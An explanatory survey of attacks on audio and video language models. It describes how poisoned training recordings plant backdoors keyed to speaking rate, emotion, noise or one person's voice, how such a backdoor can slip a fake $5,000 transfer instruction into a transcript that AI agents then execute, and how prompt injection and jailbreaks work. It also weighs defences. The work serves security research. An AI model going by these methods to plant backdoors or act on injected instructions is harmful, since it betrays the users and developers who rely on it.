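# Security vulnerabilities of multimodal large language models that process audio and video

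## How audio-video language models work and where they can be attacked

An audio-video language model is a large language model that takes sound, video or both as input along with text. A large language model is a neural network trained, mostly on written text, to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. People use audio-video models to take meeting notes, caption footage, answer questions about recordings and hold spoken conversations. Well-known examples are Google's Gemini, OpenAI's voice models and Alibaba's Qwen-Omni series. When only sound or only video is at issue, the shorter terms are "audio model" and "video model".

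Most developers build an audio-video language model from a pretrained speech recognition network, a pretrained image recognition network and a pretrained language model, then train a small component to connect them. An attacker can tamper with the recordings used to train these parts, publish a tampered part for others to download, or alter the clip that a user uploads.

### From a clip to an answer

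Suppose a user uploads a ten-second video of a cook talking to the camera and types a question about what went into the pan. Software first decodes the file, unpacking the compressed video into still frames and the soundtrack into a waveform, a list of numbers representing air pressure over time. Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes the later steps quantitatively for one large recent model.

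Qwen3.5-Omni processes audio at 16,000 samples per second, so a ten-second clip of speech contains 160,000 samples. The software converts these into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 pitch bands. The chart has one column for every 10 milliseconds, or about 1,000 for the clip. It then goes to the audio encoder, where an encoder is a pretrained network that turns a waveform or video frames into numerical features. The audio encoder compresses the chart sixteenfold along time, producing one feature vector for every 160 milliseconds, or about 62 for the clip.

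A typical camera records 25 or 30 frames a second, but a video model processes only a small sample of them. *OmniEncoder* (2026) puts the usual rate at one or two frames a second, compared with 25 audio features a second. Qwen3.5-Omni varies its sampling from video to video. *ChronusOmni* (2025), a research model, takes 64 evenly spaced frames from every video, regardless of length. For an hour of footage, that is about one frame every 56 seconds. Attackers can exploit these gaps because anything visible only between sampled frames cannot affect the answer. A vision encoder then cuts each sampled frame into patches and turns the patches into feature vectors.

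Even after this thinning, images take up most of the context window. Qwen3.5-Omni can hold about 256,000 tokens at once. Ten hours of audio, the stated maximum, take 225,000 tokens. The stated maximum for 720p video is only 400 seconds at one frame per second, which works out to up to 640 tokens per second, roughly a hundred times as many as audio needs. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) reports the same imbalance in the earlier Qwen2.5-Omni. This imbalance explains why developers put so much work into discarding visual tokens.

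A small network called the connector then converts the features into vectors of the same fixed length as those the language model learned for words. In the simplest version, which *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features* (2025) describes, the connector joins every *k* neighbouring audio features end to end, so that *T* features become *T/k*, and passes the result through a single linear layer. Other designs use a few layers, or a Q-Former, a module with a fixed set of learned queries that extract information from the features. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) calls the output "soft tokens". They go in the prompt where word tokens would, but need not correspond to any word.

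The model also needs to know what happened when. Qwen2.5-Omni divides the timeline into two-second chunks, a layout that *OmniSIFT* (2026) also follows, and places each chunk's visual tokens before its audio tokens. Qwen3.5-Omni adds timestamps, written out as ordinary text. The user's typed question joins the same sequence, and the language model produces an answer one token at a time. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, write the whole route for speech in one line, here with slightly simplified notation:

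$$t' = \mathrm{Seq}\big(\mathrm{Adp}(\mathrm{Enc}(X^{\mathrm{sp}})),\ \mathrm{Emb}(X^{\mathrm{txt}})\big)$$

$X^{\mathrm{sp}}$ is the recording, $\mathrm{Enc}$ the encoder and $\mathrm{Adp}$ the connector. $\mathrm{Emb}$ is the table that turns the typed text $X^{\mathrm{txt}}$ into vectors, $\mathrm{Seq}$ is the language model, and $t'$ is the next token of the answer. The model appends $t'$ to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Attacks on training change the functions $\mathrm{Enc}$, $\mathrm{Adp}$ and $\mathrm{Seq}$, while attacks on a finished model change only the inputs, $X^{\mathrm{sp}}$ or $X^{\mathrm{txt}}$.

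Qwen3.5-Omni can also answer in speech, and it can search the web and call external functions without being told to. An attacker who manipulates its output can therefore trigger these actions as well as mislead a reader.

Separate encoders for sound and picture are common but not universal. OmniEncoder uses one network for both, and *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes a model in which text documents, images, audio and video share most of a single encoder. Little of the security research described below covers such designs.

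### Ways of joining sound to text

Older voice systems, called cascades, keep sound away from the language model. A speech recogniser writes a transcript, the language model reads it, and a speech synthesiser may read the reply aloud. Arora and colleagues call this a strong baseline for many tasks but give three reasons for moving beyond it. A transcript drops tone, emotion and the speaker's identity, so sarcasm is lost. Transcription errors carry over into the language model's input. Running several systems in series also takes time.

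Newer models pass the sound on directly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, sort them by what the language model receives. In the continuous-feature scheme, which covers nine of the 13 models they attacked, it receives the connector's output as described above. In the discrete-token scheme the software first replaces each feature vector $e_t$ with the number of the closest entry $c_k$ in a learned codebook,

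$$z_t = \arg\min_k \lVert e_t - c_k \rVert_2 ,$$

and the language model treats that number as an extra word in its vocabulary. SpeechGPT has 1,000 such audio words; GLM-4-Voice has more than 16,000. A hybrid model, Kimi-Audio, uses both forms at once.

Rounding to a codebook can hinder attacks because a small change in the sound often leaves the nearest entry the same. The hard choice among entries also has no useful derivative, which attackers rely on. Chen and colleagues estimated the derivative instead, and their attack worked well on the models with large codebooks. It worked much less often on SpeechGPT, which they attributed to the small number of audio words available to the attacker. However, a codebook that coarse loses acoustic detail that these models are meant to preserve.

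The main security advantage of a cascade is that a person or a filter can read the transcript before the language model does. A cascade is not immune to attack. Researchers showed years ago that they could alter a recording so that a speech recogniser transcribed whatever sentence they chose, but that sentence would still appear in the transcript, where it could be checked.

Researchers disagree about how much the newer models differ from a cascade of a speech recogniser and a language model. For each of three open audio models, Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, built a cascade from the speech recogniser Whisper and the same language model that the audio model contains, then compared their answers example by example. On sorting news stories by topic, the audio model Ultravox agreed with its matching cascade almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 means full agreement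 and 0 means no more than chance), and when both were wrong they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio diverged more from its cascade, with a kappa of 0.54 on judging sentiment. Billa also recovered the words of the transcript from the models' internal states, and found that erasing the text-like part of those states damaged performance.

So on clear, ordinary speech, some of these models work much like cascades. This offers limited reassurance, because reading an internal transcript requires the model's weights and research tools, and no operator of a commercial voice service can count on having both. Billa's tests also used only clean speech and background babble, with no deliberate attacks. Under babble as loud as the speaker, Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, lost 10.2 percentage points on sentiment while a Whisper cascade lost 2.6, so agreement on clean recordings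 is weak evidence of how the models behave on difficult ones.

### What sound and video change

An attacker can make finer changes to audio and video than to text. Qwen3.5-Omni's vocabulary has about 250,000 entries, and swapping one for another visibly changes a word. The ten-second clip has 160,000 sound readings, and a single 720p frame has about 2.8 million colour values. An attacker can change all of these slightly at once without a person noticing. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that attackers can apply gradient methods directly to images because the values are continuous. A gradient here gives the direction in which to change each input number to push the answer towards the attacker's goal. The same reasoning applies to waveforms and video frames.

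People also have no easy way to check how such a model interpreted its input. OpenAI's *Realtime* reference, the manual for its voice interface, says that the models accept audio natively and that any transcript of the user's speech comes from a separate recogniser. That transcript may arrive before or after the reply, may diverge from the model's interpretation, and should be treated only as "a rough guide". An operator who keeps transcripts as a safety log is therefore recording a different model's interpretation of the sound. If an attacker has tuned a recording against the voice model alone, the log may show nothing suspicious.

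The third difference is that audio worsens a weakness text-only models already have. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language models to the fact that data and instructions arrive through one channel. They compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. A text-only assistant has this problem whenever it reads a web page. Chen and colleagues argue that the problem is worse with audio because speech is a normal way of giving orders. A user may speak a request and attach a recording of other people speaking, and the resulting features don't reliably mark which voice is giving instructions and which voices are material to summarise.

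Developers use safety training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Many audio models start from a language model that has already had its instruction and safety training in text. Developers then attach the encoder and train further, mainly so that the language model can interpret the encoder's output. Spoken requests may therefore be an example of what Vassilev and colleagues call mismatched generalization, a general weakness in which a model understands inputs that its safety training did not cover. The argument is weaker for a model such as Qwen3.5-Omni, which learned from sound, pictures and text together from an early stage, although learning to understand speech early does not by itself teach a model to refuse spoken requests.

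### Why developers rely on other people's data and models

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, link the security problem to a shortage of good audio-visual training data and of the computing power to learn from it. They write that researchers are therefore "compelled" to use third-party data (recordings or labels that somebody else collected) and open base models (pretrained models that others adapt instead of training their own from scratch). Developers then have to trust the supplier of each dataset and model they use.

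They offer this as an observation about research practice, but it does not hold for everyone. Qwen Team reports more than 100 million hours of audio-visual training data. It trained its audio encoder alone on 40 million hours of speech, with transcripts generated by another of its models, Qwen3-ASR, because no workforce could type out that much. Yet figures of this size also support the argument, since hardly any university group could match even the 680,000 hours used to train Whisper, which much of the field reuses.

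ChronusOmni is an example of a model built largely from existing components. It starts from Ola, an open model based on the language model Qwen2.5-7B. It uses OryxViT to encode images, Whisper to encode speech, and BEATs to encode music and other sounds. Two of the three datasets in the main training stage were existing collections. That stage changed only the language model's weights and kept all encoders and connectors frozen.

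Freezing the encoder is sensible engineering, and Arora and colleagues describe it as the usual practice. However, any fault in a pretrained encoder, accidental or planted, then passes unchanged into the new model. Retraining may not remove the fault. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which hidden behaviour in a pretrained model survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

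### Four kinds of attack

Four terms recur throughout the research. They differ in who the attacker is, what that person can reach, and when.

| Attack | Who | What they can touch | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | The user, or anyone who handles a recording before the model does | The sound or pixels of an input | After training, while the model is in use |
| Backdoor | A supplier of training data or of a pretrained component | Training examples or weights, and later an input that carries the trigger | During training, and again during use |
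| Jailbreak | The user | The whole input: speech, video and typed text | During use |
| Prompt injection | A third party | Only the material that the model processes for a user | During use, often before the user has asked anything |

An **adversarial perturbation** is a small change to an input, computed to make a model err. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for a recording and $\delta$ for the change. In the form that Wen and colleagues give, with lightly adapted symbols, the attacker wants

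$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x), \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon .$$

The bound $\epsilon$ keeps the change small. To force a particular output $y_{\mathrm{target}}$, the attacker searches for

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y_{\mathrm{target}}\big),$$

where $L$ measures how far the model's output is from the target. An attacker who would be content with any mistake instead maximises the distance from the correct output $y$.

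The definition comes from classifiers and speech recognisers, where an answer is either right or wrong. For a model that writes free text, "err" needs a more specific meaning, and attackers usually define it as producing a sentence they have chosen. The bound is also an imperfect guide to whether people will notice the change, since a small $\lVert\delta\rVert$ means only that the change is numerically small. Wen and colleagues cite work by Vadillo and a co-author which found that the customary measures predict poorly whether a listener will notice.

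A **backdoor** is a hidden behaviour, learned in training, that appears only when a chosen signal is present. That signal, the trigger, can be a sound, a speaking rate or a particular voice. The usual route is poisoning, which means planting altered examples in training data. The attacker takes some of the examples, adds the trigger to each recording $x$ to make $x'$, and replaces the correct label $y$ with a chosen one, $y'$. The developer, who suspects nothing, then trains on the mixture:

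$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \Big( \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\mathrm{clean}}} L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\in D_{\mathrm{poisoned}}} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y'\big) \Big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The first term rewards normal behaviour on normal recordings, and the second rewards the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present. If training succeeds at both, $f_{\theta^*}(x)=y$ and $f_{\theta^*}(x')=y'$. The first term makes backdoors hard to find, because a developer who tests the model on clean recordings will see good results. An attacker who controls the training can skip the poisoned dataset and publish the finished weights.

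A **jailbreak** is an input by which a user gets a model to give an answer that its safety training should make it refuse. Wen and colleagues formalise it much like a perturbation, as an altered recording that stays within $\epsilon$ of the original. This definition is too narrow because jailbreakers attack a model in their own conversation and have no one to hide the alteration from. Many spoken jailbreaks are also just persuasive requests, with no original recording to resemble.

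**Prompt injection** is an instruction that a third party places in material the model processes for a user. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) uses invented characters to show how it differs from a jailbreak. In the jailbreak, Alice manipulates her own prompt to get bomb-making instructions. In the prompt injection, a dishonest seller, Charlie, hides content in a product page so that the shopping assistant in Bob's browser recommends Charlie's goods, making Bob an innocent victim. For audio models, Chen and colleagues give the examples of a downloaded recording, another participant's microphone in an online meeting, and media that an automated assistant fetches. In these cases the attacker cannot see or change what the user asks, and has good reason to keep the tampering inaudible.

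Terminology varies between authors. Vassilev and colleagues call the third-party version indirect prompt injection, while Chen and colleagues treat jailbreaks as direct prompt injection. The categories also overlap, since a perturbation is a technique while a jailbreak or an injection is a purpose. Chen and colleagues, for example, deliver a prompt injection through an adversarial perturbation.

### What the attacker knows

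Vassilev and colleagues define white-box attackers as those with full knowledge of a system, including its training data and architecture, and black-box attackers as those with little or no knowledge beyond what ordinary use reveals. Grey-box attackers fall in between. For language models, the distinction depends in practice on access to the weights. A white-box attacker can compute gradients and so solve the minimisation for $\delta^*$ more or less directly. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Shayegani and colleagues explain that such an attacker can prepare the attack on a stand-in model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target.

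Open weights are model parameters that anyone may download, inspect and modify, and they make the distinction between white-box and black-box attacks less clear. Chen and colleagues assume a white-box attacker throughout. They justify this by arguing that many providers publish their audio models, and others publish close relatives of the ones they sell. Vassilev and colleagues similarly note that attacks developed on an open text model can also work on a closed one.

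Poisoning can require even less knowledge of the target. An attacker who adds altered recordings to a public dataset may never see the weights of a model trained on them, and does not need to know which developers will download the data.

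## Poisoned recordings in third-party training data

Suppose a developer wants an audio model to refuse dangerous spoken requests, and fine-tunes it on a public dataset that pairs recordings of such requests with written refusals. Someone has tampered with a few dozen of the pairs so that the speaker talks unusually fast and the written answer complies. After training, the model still refuses dangerous requests spoken at a normal pace, but it answers the fast ones.

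### How a few recordings teach a hidden rule

For each pair of recording and answer, training adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. Dangerous requests appear in both the unaltered and the altered pairs, so the content of a request does not predict which answer follows, but a rule based on speaking rate fits every example. The altered recordings all share this signal, so the small adjustments they cause add up. Ordinary labelling errors would mostly cancel out because the recordings they affect have nothing in common.

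Tests on clean recordings miss such a rule, and the training loss, which is the model's average error on its training examples, is not much more help. If 5% of the examples are altered, they account for only 5% of the average, and the error on them falls as well once the model has learned the rule. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, measured the effect by training three audio models with and without altered recordings and subtracting one loss from the other at every step $t$:

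$$\Delta L(t) = L_{\mathrm{triggered}}(t) - L_{\mathrm{clean}}(t)$$

The variance of this difference stayed between 0.003 and 0.030, depending on the model and the trigger, and in most cases the poisoned run had the slightly lower loss. A developer could not make this comparison in practice, since it requires a clean copy of the same dataset, and would see little unusual in the poisoned run's loss curve alone.

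### Triggers that a transcript does not show

A developer can search text for a trigger such as a rare word or an odd phrase. In a recording, the trigger can also be the background noise, speaking rate, emotional tone, accent or speaker, none of which appear in a transcript. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) lists ultrasonic tones, birdsong, footsteps and the echo of a particular room among the signals that researchers had already used against small speech classifiers.

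Lin and colleagues studied the same question in audio models. They built AudioSafe, a set of 2,000 items covering nine kinds of risk: harassment, child abuse, malware, physical harm, politics, privacy, fraud, economic harm and hacking. A model should refuse every request in it. They then added a trigger to 5% of the training recordings (at most 100, given AudioSafe's size) and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. They also mixed in 1,000 ordinary dialogues so that the models could still hold a conversation.

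The table gives the attack success rate for each trigger on AudioSafe, in percent. The last column shows how often the poisoned models still refused when the trigger was absent, averaged over the three.

| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o | Average | Refusals without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Emotion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.3 |
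| Background noise | 82.0 | 98.0 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 99.3 |
| Accent | 34.3 | 40.7 | 78.2 | 51.1 | 98.9 |
| Volume | 6.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 89.6 |

The paper's abstract gives a figure above 90% for noise, while its introduction gives 88.7%, which is the AudioSafe average. On three other collections of harmful requests (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench), the figures for noise were between 90% and 99%, so the average over all four is about 93.5%. Speed and emotion also worked on the other collections, with averages of at least 93.7%.

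Emotion required the fewest altered recordings. It passed 90% on all three models when 3% of the recordings, at most 60, were altered. According to the introduction, both emotion and speed exceed 95% at that rate, but in the detailed results, the outcome for speed depends on the model. MiniCPM-o was the easiest to poison at low rates, while the two Qwen models generally needed more altered recordings.

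Volume barely works as a trigger. The attack on the volume-poisoned Qwen2.5-Omni succeeded only 5.2% of the time when the trigger was present, yet the model failed to refuse 18% of harmful requests without it. The altered training examples had weakened the model's refusals but had not taught it to drop them in response to the trigger. Lin and colleagues suggest that audio encoders are insensitive to loudness, though they did not test this by examining the encoders.

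When accent was the trigger, the poisoning looked more like general damage to the models' safety behavior than a hidden rule. On AdvBench, the accent-poisoned models complied with 53% of the triggered requests and refused only 55% of the untriggered ones, so an ordinary safety test would catch the problem.

The right-hand column of the table measures "normal behaviour" only by refusals of harmful requests. Lin and colleagues do not report whether the poisoned models transcribed speech as well as before, or how often they refused harmless questions.

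Not every acoustic trigger has been shown to work with so little poisoned data. Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, added a quiet snippet of synthetic speech to recordings used to train emotion classifiers. They refer to "low poisoning ratios" in their abstract, but the lowest they tried was 10%, and their main comparison uses 60%. Even then, success ranged from 37.5% to 100% depending on the model and the language. A larger concern is that an attacker with a speech synthesiser can produce any number of altered recordings in any voice without recording anyone.

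### One person's voice as the trigger

In most backdoor attacks on audio, the attacker has to add the trigger to the recording when the model is in use, by playing a sound or speeding up the clip. Krčo and colleagues removed that step with a speaker-activated backdoor, whose trigger is the natural voice of a chosen person. The model misbehaves whenever that person speaks and works normally for everyone else.

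The attack trained the model in two stages. The first made the model better at telling speakers apart, and the second tied one speaker to the attacker's chosen output. For the main target, the actor Judi Dench, the attack needed two minutes of real recordings, supplemented with cloned speech. More real audio made almost no difference. The tests of the attack used only real recordings from sessions kept out of training.

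The simplest version of the backdoor replaces whatever the target says with a fixed phrase. It worked on 90.2% of Dench's clips in the speech recogniser Whisper-medium and 97.0% in NVIDIA's Parakeet, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0% of other speakers' clips. Four other actors' voices triggered the backdoor in Whisper-medium only 50% to 68% of the time. Over a simulated telephone line, the rate for Dench fell to 53%, with a standard deviation of 49 points over three training runs, so the backdoor must have almost stopped working in at least one of them. The backdoor meant for Naomi Watts was also triggered by 10.9% of clips from the speakers who sounded most like her.

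Audio language models could be poisoned, but the attack was hard to hide. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B produced the attacker's phrase on 92.4% of the target speaker's recordings, but also on 19.5% of other people's recordings in FLEURS, a standard multilingual speech benchmark. For the 3B version, the latter figure was 26.1%. Any developer who ran that benchmark would notice the problem. Krčo and colleagues suspect that the typed instruction these models also receive weakens the trigger, and that the second stage of training overwrites some of what the model learned earlier.

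A subtler version of the attack flips the meaning of the target's words by inserting or removing a "not". It succeeded on 35% of the clips where such an edit was possible, compared with 3.4% for an unpoisoned model. It also raised Whisper-medium's word error rate on FLEURS from 6.7% to 19.7%.

The most harmful version appends an instruction to transfer $5,000 to the end of the target's transcript, which then goes to an AI agent with access to a simulated bank account. Whisper-medium inserted the instruction in 93.2% of the target's clips, and the agents made the transfer in 48% (Claude Haiku) to 82% (Claude Opus) of those cases. The attack works without compromising the agent, which receives the instruction as part of its user's message and has no access to the audio that would show the user never said it.

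Krčo and colleagues assume that the attacker planting this backdoor has access to the fine-tuning process, such as a malicious insider or a compromised supplier, and not just control of the data. But one of their control experiments comes close to ordinary poisoning. They skipped the first stage and trained only on relabelled recordings of the target. The fixed phrase worked about as often as with both stages, but there were more false alarms and transcription was worse. Someone who controlled only the training data might therefore manage this cruder version. The negation attack depended much more on the first stage and fell to 12.6% without it.

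### Poisoned video

Much less is known about video. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2020) showed that altering a small share of training clips could plant a backdoor in a network that classifies actions. *Look, Listen, and Attack* (2023) extended the work to clips with sound. It also showed that effects that occur naturally in video, such as motion blur and lagging frames, could act as triggers and get past defences designed for still images. Attacks that poisoned both sound and picture had extremely high success rates. When only one was poisoned, combining separate audio and video predictions at the end could weaken the backdoor, but merging the features early did not. Audio-video language models feed both streams into one sequence, which is closer to early merging.

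All of these are classifiers with a fixed list of answers. Most of the backdoor attacks that Wen and colleagues list for audio-visual models also target this kind of system, in action recognition, speaker identification and older speech recognition. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), a survey for practitioners, describes an attack that used a stand-in model to find the most influential training examples and poisoned only those, with high success on audio-visual speech recognition. *BadVideo* (2025) poisoned pairs of video and text and exceeded 80% success with 20% of the data altered, but it targeted models that generate video from a description. There seems to be no published poisoning rate for a language model that answers questions about video.

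Still images are the nearest comparison. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) fine-tuned two image-text models on about 20,000 clean examples and some 200 poisoned ones, or roughly 1%. Triggers in the typed question made both models refuse almost every time. Results for image triggers varied widely. A pattern blended into the picture forced refusals 97.3% of the time in LLaVA-1.5 and 64.3% in Qwen2.5-VL, while another standard image trigger succeeded 0% and 5.2% of the time. When the attack used both typed and image triggers, the typed one tended to dominate.

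In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues achieved a 97% attack success rate on older image-text models by poisoning only 0.2% of the training data. They also found that many standard triggers, especially image triggers, work less well when users' pictures differ in style from the attacker's. Video and audio models would probably show the same effect, given how much a telephone line weakened the voice trigger. *Under the Skin* (2026) describes planting a backdoor in one medium and triggering it through another, so screening only the poisoned medium may not be enough.

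### Who could alter the data

The easiest route for an outsider is to publish a dataset. *CBV* (2026), an attack on image-text models, assumes that the attacker uploads a poisoned dataset to a public repository and waits for others to train on it. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) names downloaded datasets and downloaded models as two commonly exploited openings. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) examines backdoors inside a downloaded speech encoder. The AudioSafe experiment fits the dataset route well because, although Lin and colleagues call their attacker white-box, the poisoning they tested requires control only of some recordings and their answers.

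Tampering with a dataset that people already trust is harder, but it can be cheap when the dataset is a list of web addresses. Many image-text datasets take this form, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) found that suitable domains in LAION-400M, a list of 400 million captioned images, could be bought for a total of $1,000. The researchers left the live sites alone and tested the attack by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy, 0.00025% of the dataset, and training a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. A second attack, which made harmless images register as obscene, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

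Audio-visual datasets are often distributed as links too, but most of the links lead to YouTube. Google's AudioSet, for example, is a list of YouTube video identifiers with start and end times. YouTube issues a new identifier for every upload and doesn't let anyone replace the file behind an existing one, so the expired-domain attack has no direct equivalent. An attacker would have to upload altered clips in advance and hope that the dataset's collectors choose them.

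Even then, the attacker would control the sound and picture but not the labels. VoxCeleb2, the collection of celebrity interviews that Krčo and colleagues used, comes without transcripts, so they generated their own with Whisper-large. Qwen Team also relied on machine transcripts. A fast-talking clip labeled this way gets a correct transcript, so the attack from the AudioSafe experiment fails. The attacker is left with a clean-label attack, which alters the recording but keeps the correct label. CBV and the 2020 work on video classifiers are both of this kind, but neither covers audio language models.

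An attacker who controls the labels is also easier to detect. The AudioSafe poison is hard to hear, but it includes up to 100 written answers that help with harmful requests, such as those involving malware or fraud, in a file where every other answer to such a request is a refusal. Anyone who read the answers or ran a text filter over them would have a good chance of finding the poisoned ones. A transcript altered only by adding a "not" would be much harder to spot.

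Companies that fine-tune models for customers also risk training on poisoned data, because the customer supplies the data. *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, by Rong, Huang and colleagues, considers a medical startup that uploads X-rays and reports, or a client whose upload contains images with a hidden trigger. The provider cannot easily judge whether unfamiliar specialist data have been poisoned, and no clean version exists for comparison.

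Percentages from these experiments may not carry over to larger datasets. Three percent of AudioSafe is 60 recordings, while 3% of the 680,000 hours behind Whisper would be more than 20,000 hours of audio. If a backdoor needs a fixed share of the data, large training runs are practically safe from outsiders. For text models, however, the share does not seem to matter. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. The AudioSafe experiments varied the percentage on only one small dataset, so they cannot show whether a backdoor in an audio model needs a fixed share or a fixed number of poisoned recordings.

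### Filtering the input and repairing the model

One defence is to strip everything except speech from a recording before the model processes it. Lin and colleagues did this with Silero-VAD, a voice-activity detector, which finds the stretches of a recording that contain speech. The filter cut the average success rate of noise triggers from 88.7% to 1.3%, but it did far less against triggers in the speech itself. Speed triggers still worked 95% of the time on Qwen2.5-Omni and 100% on MiniCPM-o, and emotion triggers 97.9% and 96%. Only Qwen2-Audio benefited much, with speed falling to 55% and emotion to 35%, which are still high rates for a backdoor. The filter also prevents a model from describing music, alarms or a barking dog, because it removes those sounds, and refusal tests don't measure this loss.

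They also tried Fine-Mixing, which blends the poisoned model's weights with those of a clean one. On Qwen2-Audio it eliminated the emotion and noise triggers, but the speed trigger still succeeded 65% of the time. On MiniCPM-o it eliminated the emotion trigger, but the speed and noise triggers still succeeded more than 90% of the time. On Qwen2.5-Omni it damaged the model so badly that it produced hallucinations and irrelevant replies. As a result, refusals of ordinary harmful requests fell below 25% for every trigger and close to zero for three of them. The low attack success rate there (23% or less) is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor was gone.

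Fine-tuning the finished model again on clean recordings worked better against the voice trigger, at least in Whisper-medium, where European Parliament speeches alone reduced the attack's success rate to 2.3% or less. Krčo and colleagues conclude that their attack mainly threatens models that people deploy unchanged. But in Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the same speeches lowered the average success rate only from about 46% to 32%.

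Krčo and colleagues also disguised the speaker's voice before the model processed it. This cut the attack's success rate to 13% or less on both models. When they assumed the attacker expected the disguise and trained on disguised samples, the success rate returned to between 53% and 99%.

For fine-tuning services, Rong and colleagues propose a check at inference time that keeps the image, replaces the words of the question with random ones, and runs the model again. Normally the answer changes and the model becomes less certain, but when an image trigger controls the model, it repeats its answer with the same confidence. They measure certainty by the average entropy $H$ of the predicted words, and flag an input when the gap $|H(a)-H(\tilde a)|$ between the original answer $a$ and the new answer $\tilde a$ is small. The method needs no access to the weights and no clean reference data, and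 they report large reductions in attack success on image-text models.

This check would be hard to apply to spoken requests because the question and the trigger are in the same recording, so there is no separate text to scramble. It also relies on the backdoor always producing the same answer, but a model trained to comply with any request spoken at high speed gives a different answer to each question.

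### Why more clean data can make a backdoor stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that diluting a suspicious dataset with clean examples can increase the risk instead of reducing it. They instructed a language model to answer in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists, made without the instruction and for users with other names, the trained model answered 72% of Michael's ordinary questions in German but never answered other users in German.

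Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. The name and the number task always appear together, so training can attribute the odd behaviour to either one, and it favours the task. An ordinary conversation involves no number lists, so the behaviour stays hidden. Clean lists without the name rule out the task as the cause and leave only the name. In a simple regression model, the share $L$ of the behaviour that appears in response to the trigger is

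$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)} ,$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and $q$, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ stand for how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L\approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones raises it to 0.76. Adding unrelated data ($q=0$) leaves it at 0.03.

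Experiments broadly agree that the effect of clean data on a backdoor depends on which examples the clean data resembles. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. In an image classifier for handwritten digits, adding clean examples of the digits that had been poisoned raised the backdoor's success on other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean examples of those other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

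Clarke and colleagues did not test sound, and their language models were small. Earlier studies they cite found that clean data made no difference or weakened the poison. The result is still relevant to audio, because speech datasets naturally provide the contrast. In AudioSafe, at least 95% of the training recordings are requests of the same type without the trigger, each paired with a refusal. A developer who tested a suspicious batch separately might see no effect, then create the backdoor by merging the batch with clean data.

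Clean examples that contain the trigger should weaken the backdoor, since they train the model to respond normally to a fast speaker or a particular voice. Krčo and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni 3B on other celebrities' voices left the backdoor for Naomi Watts working 30% of the time, but including correctly labelled recordings of Watts reduced this to zero. A developer rarely knows whose voice to include, but can vary speed, noise and emotion at random across the clean recordings without knowing which one an attacker chose. Neither Krčo and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested that defence.

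## Backdoors carried by reused open components

A developer can check every recording in a dataset and still end up with a backdoor, because the backdoor may come with the encoder, connector or language model that training starts from. Training on clean data might overwrite it, depending on which component the attacker altered and what the finished model has to do.

### Which component holds the backdoor

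*Where Do Backdoors Live?*, by Fortier and colleagues (October 2025, since revised), examines where a backdoor resides in a speech language model. The researchers adapted SpeechLLM, an open-source model with the usual encoder, connector and language model. Training changes the language model only through LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns small matrices to add to them. The researchers used a typewriter click as the trigger, mixing it into some of the training recordings at a fixed volume and giving those recordings false answers. For transcription, the clicks had to run through the whole recording, while a shorter sound was enough for identifying the speaker's emotion, gender or age.

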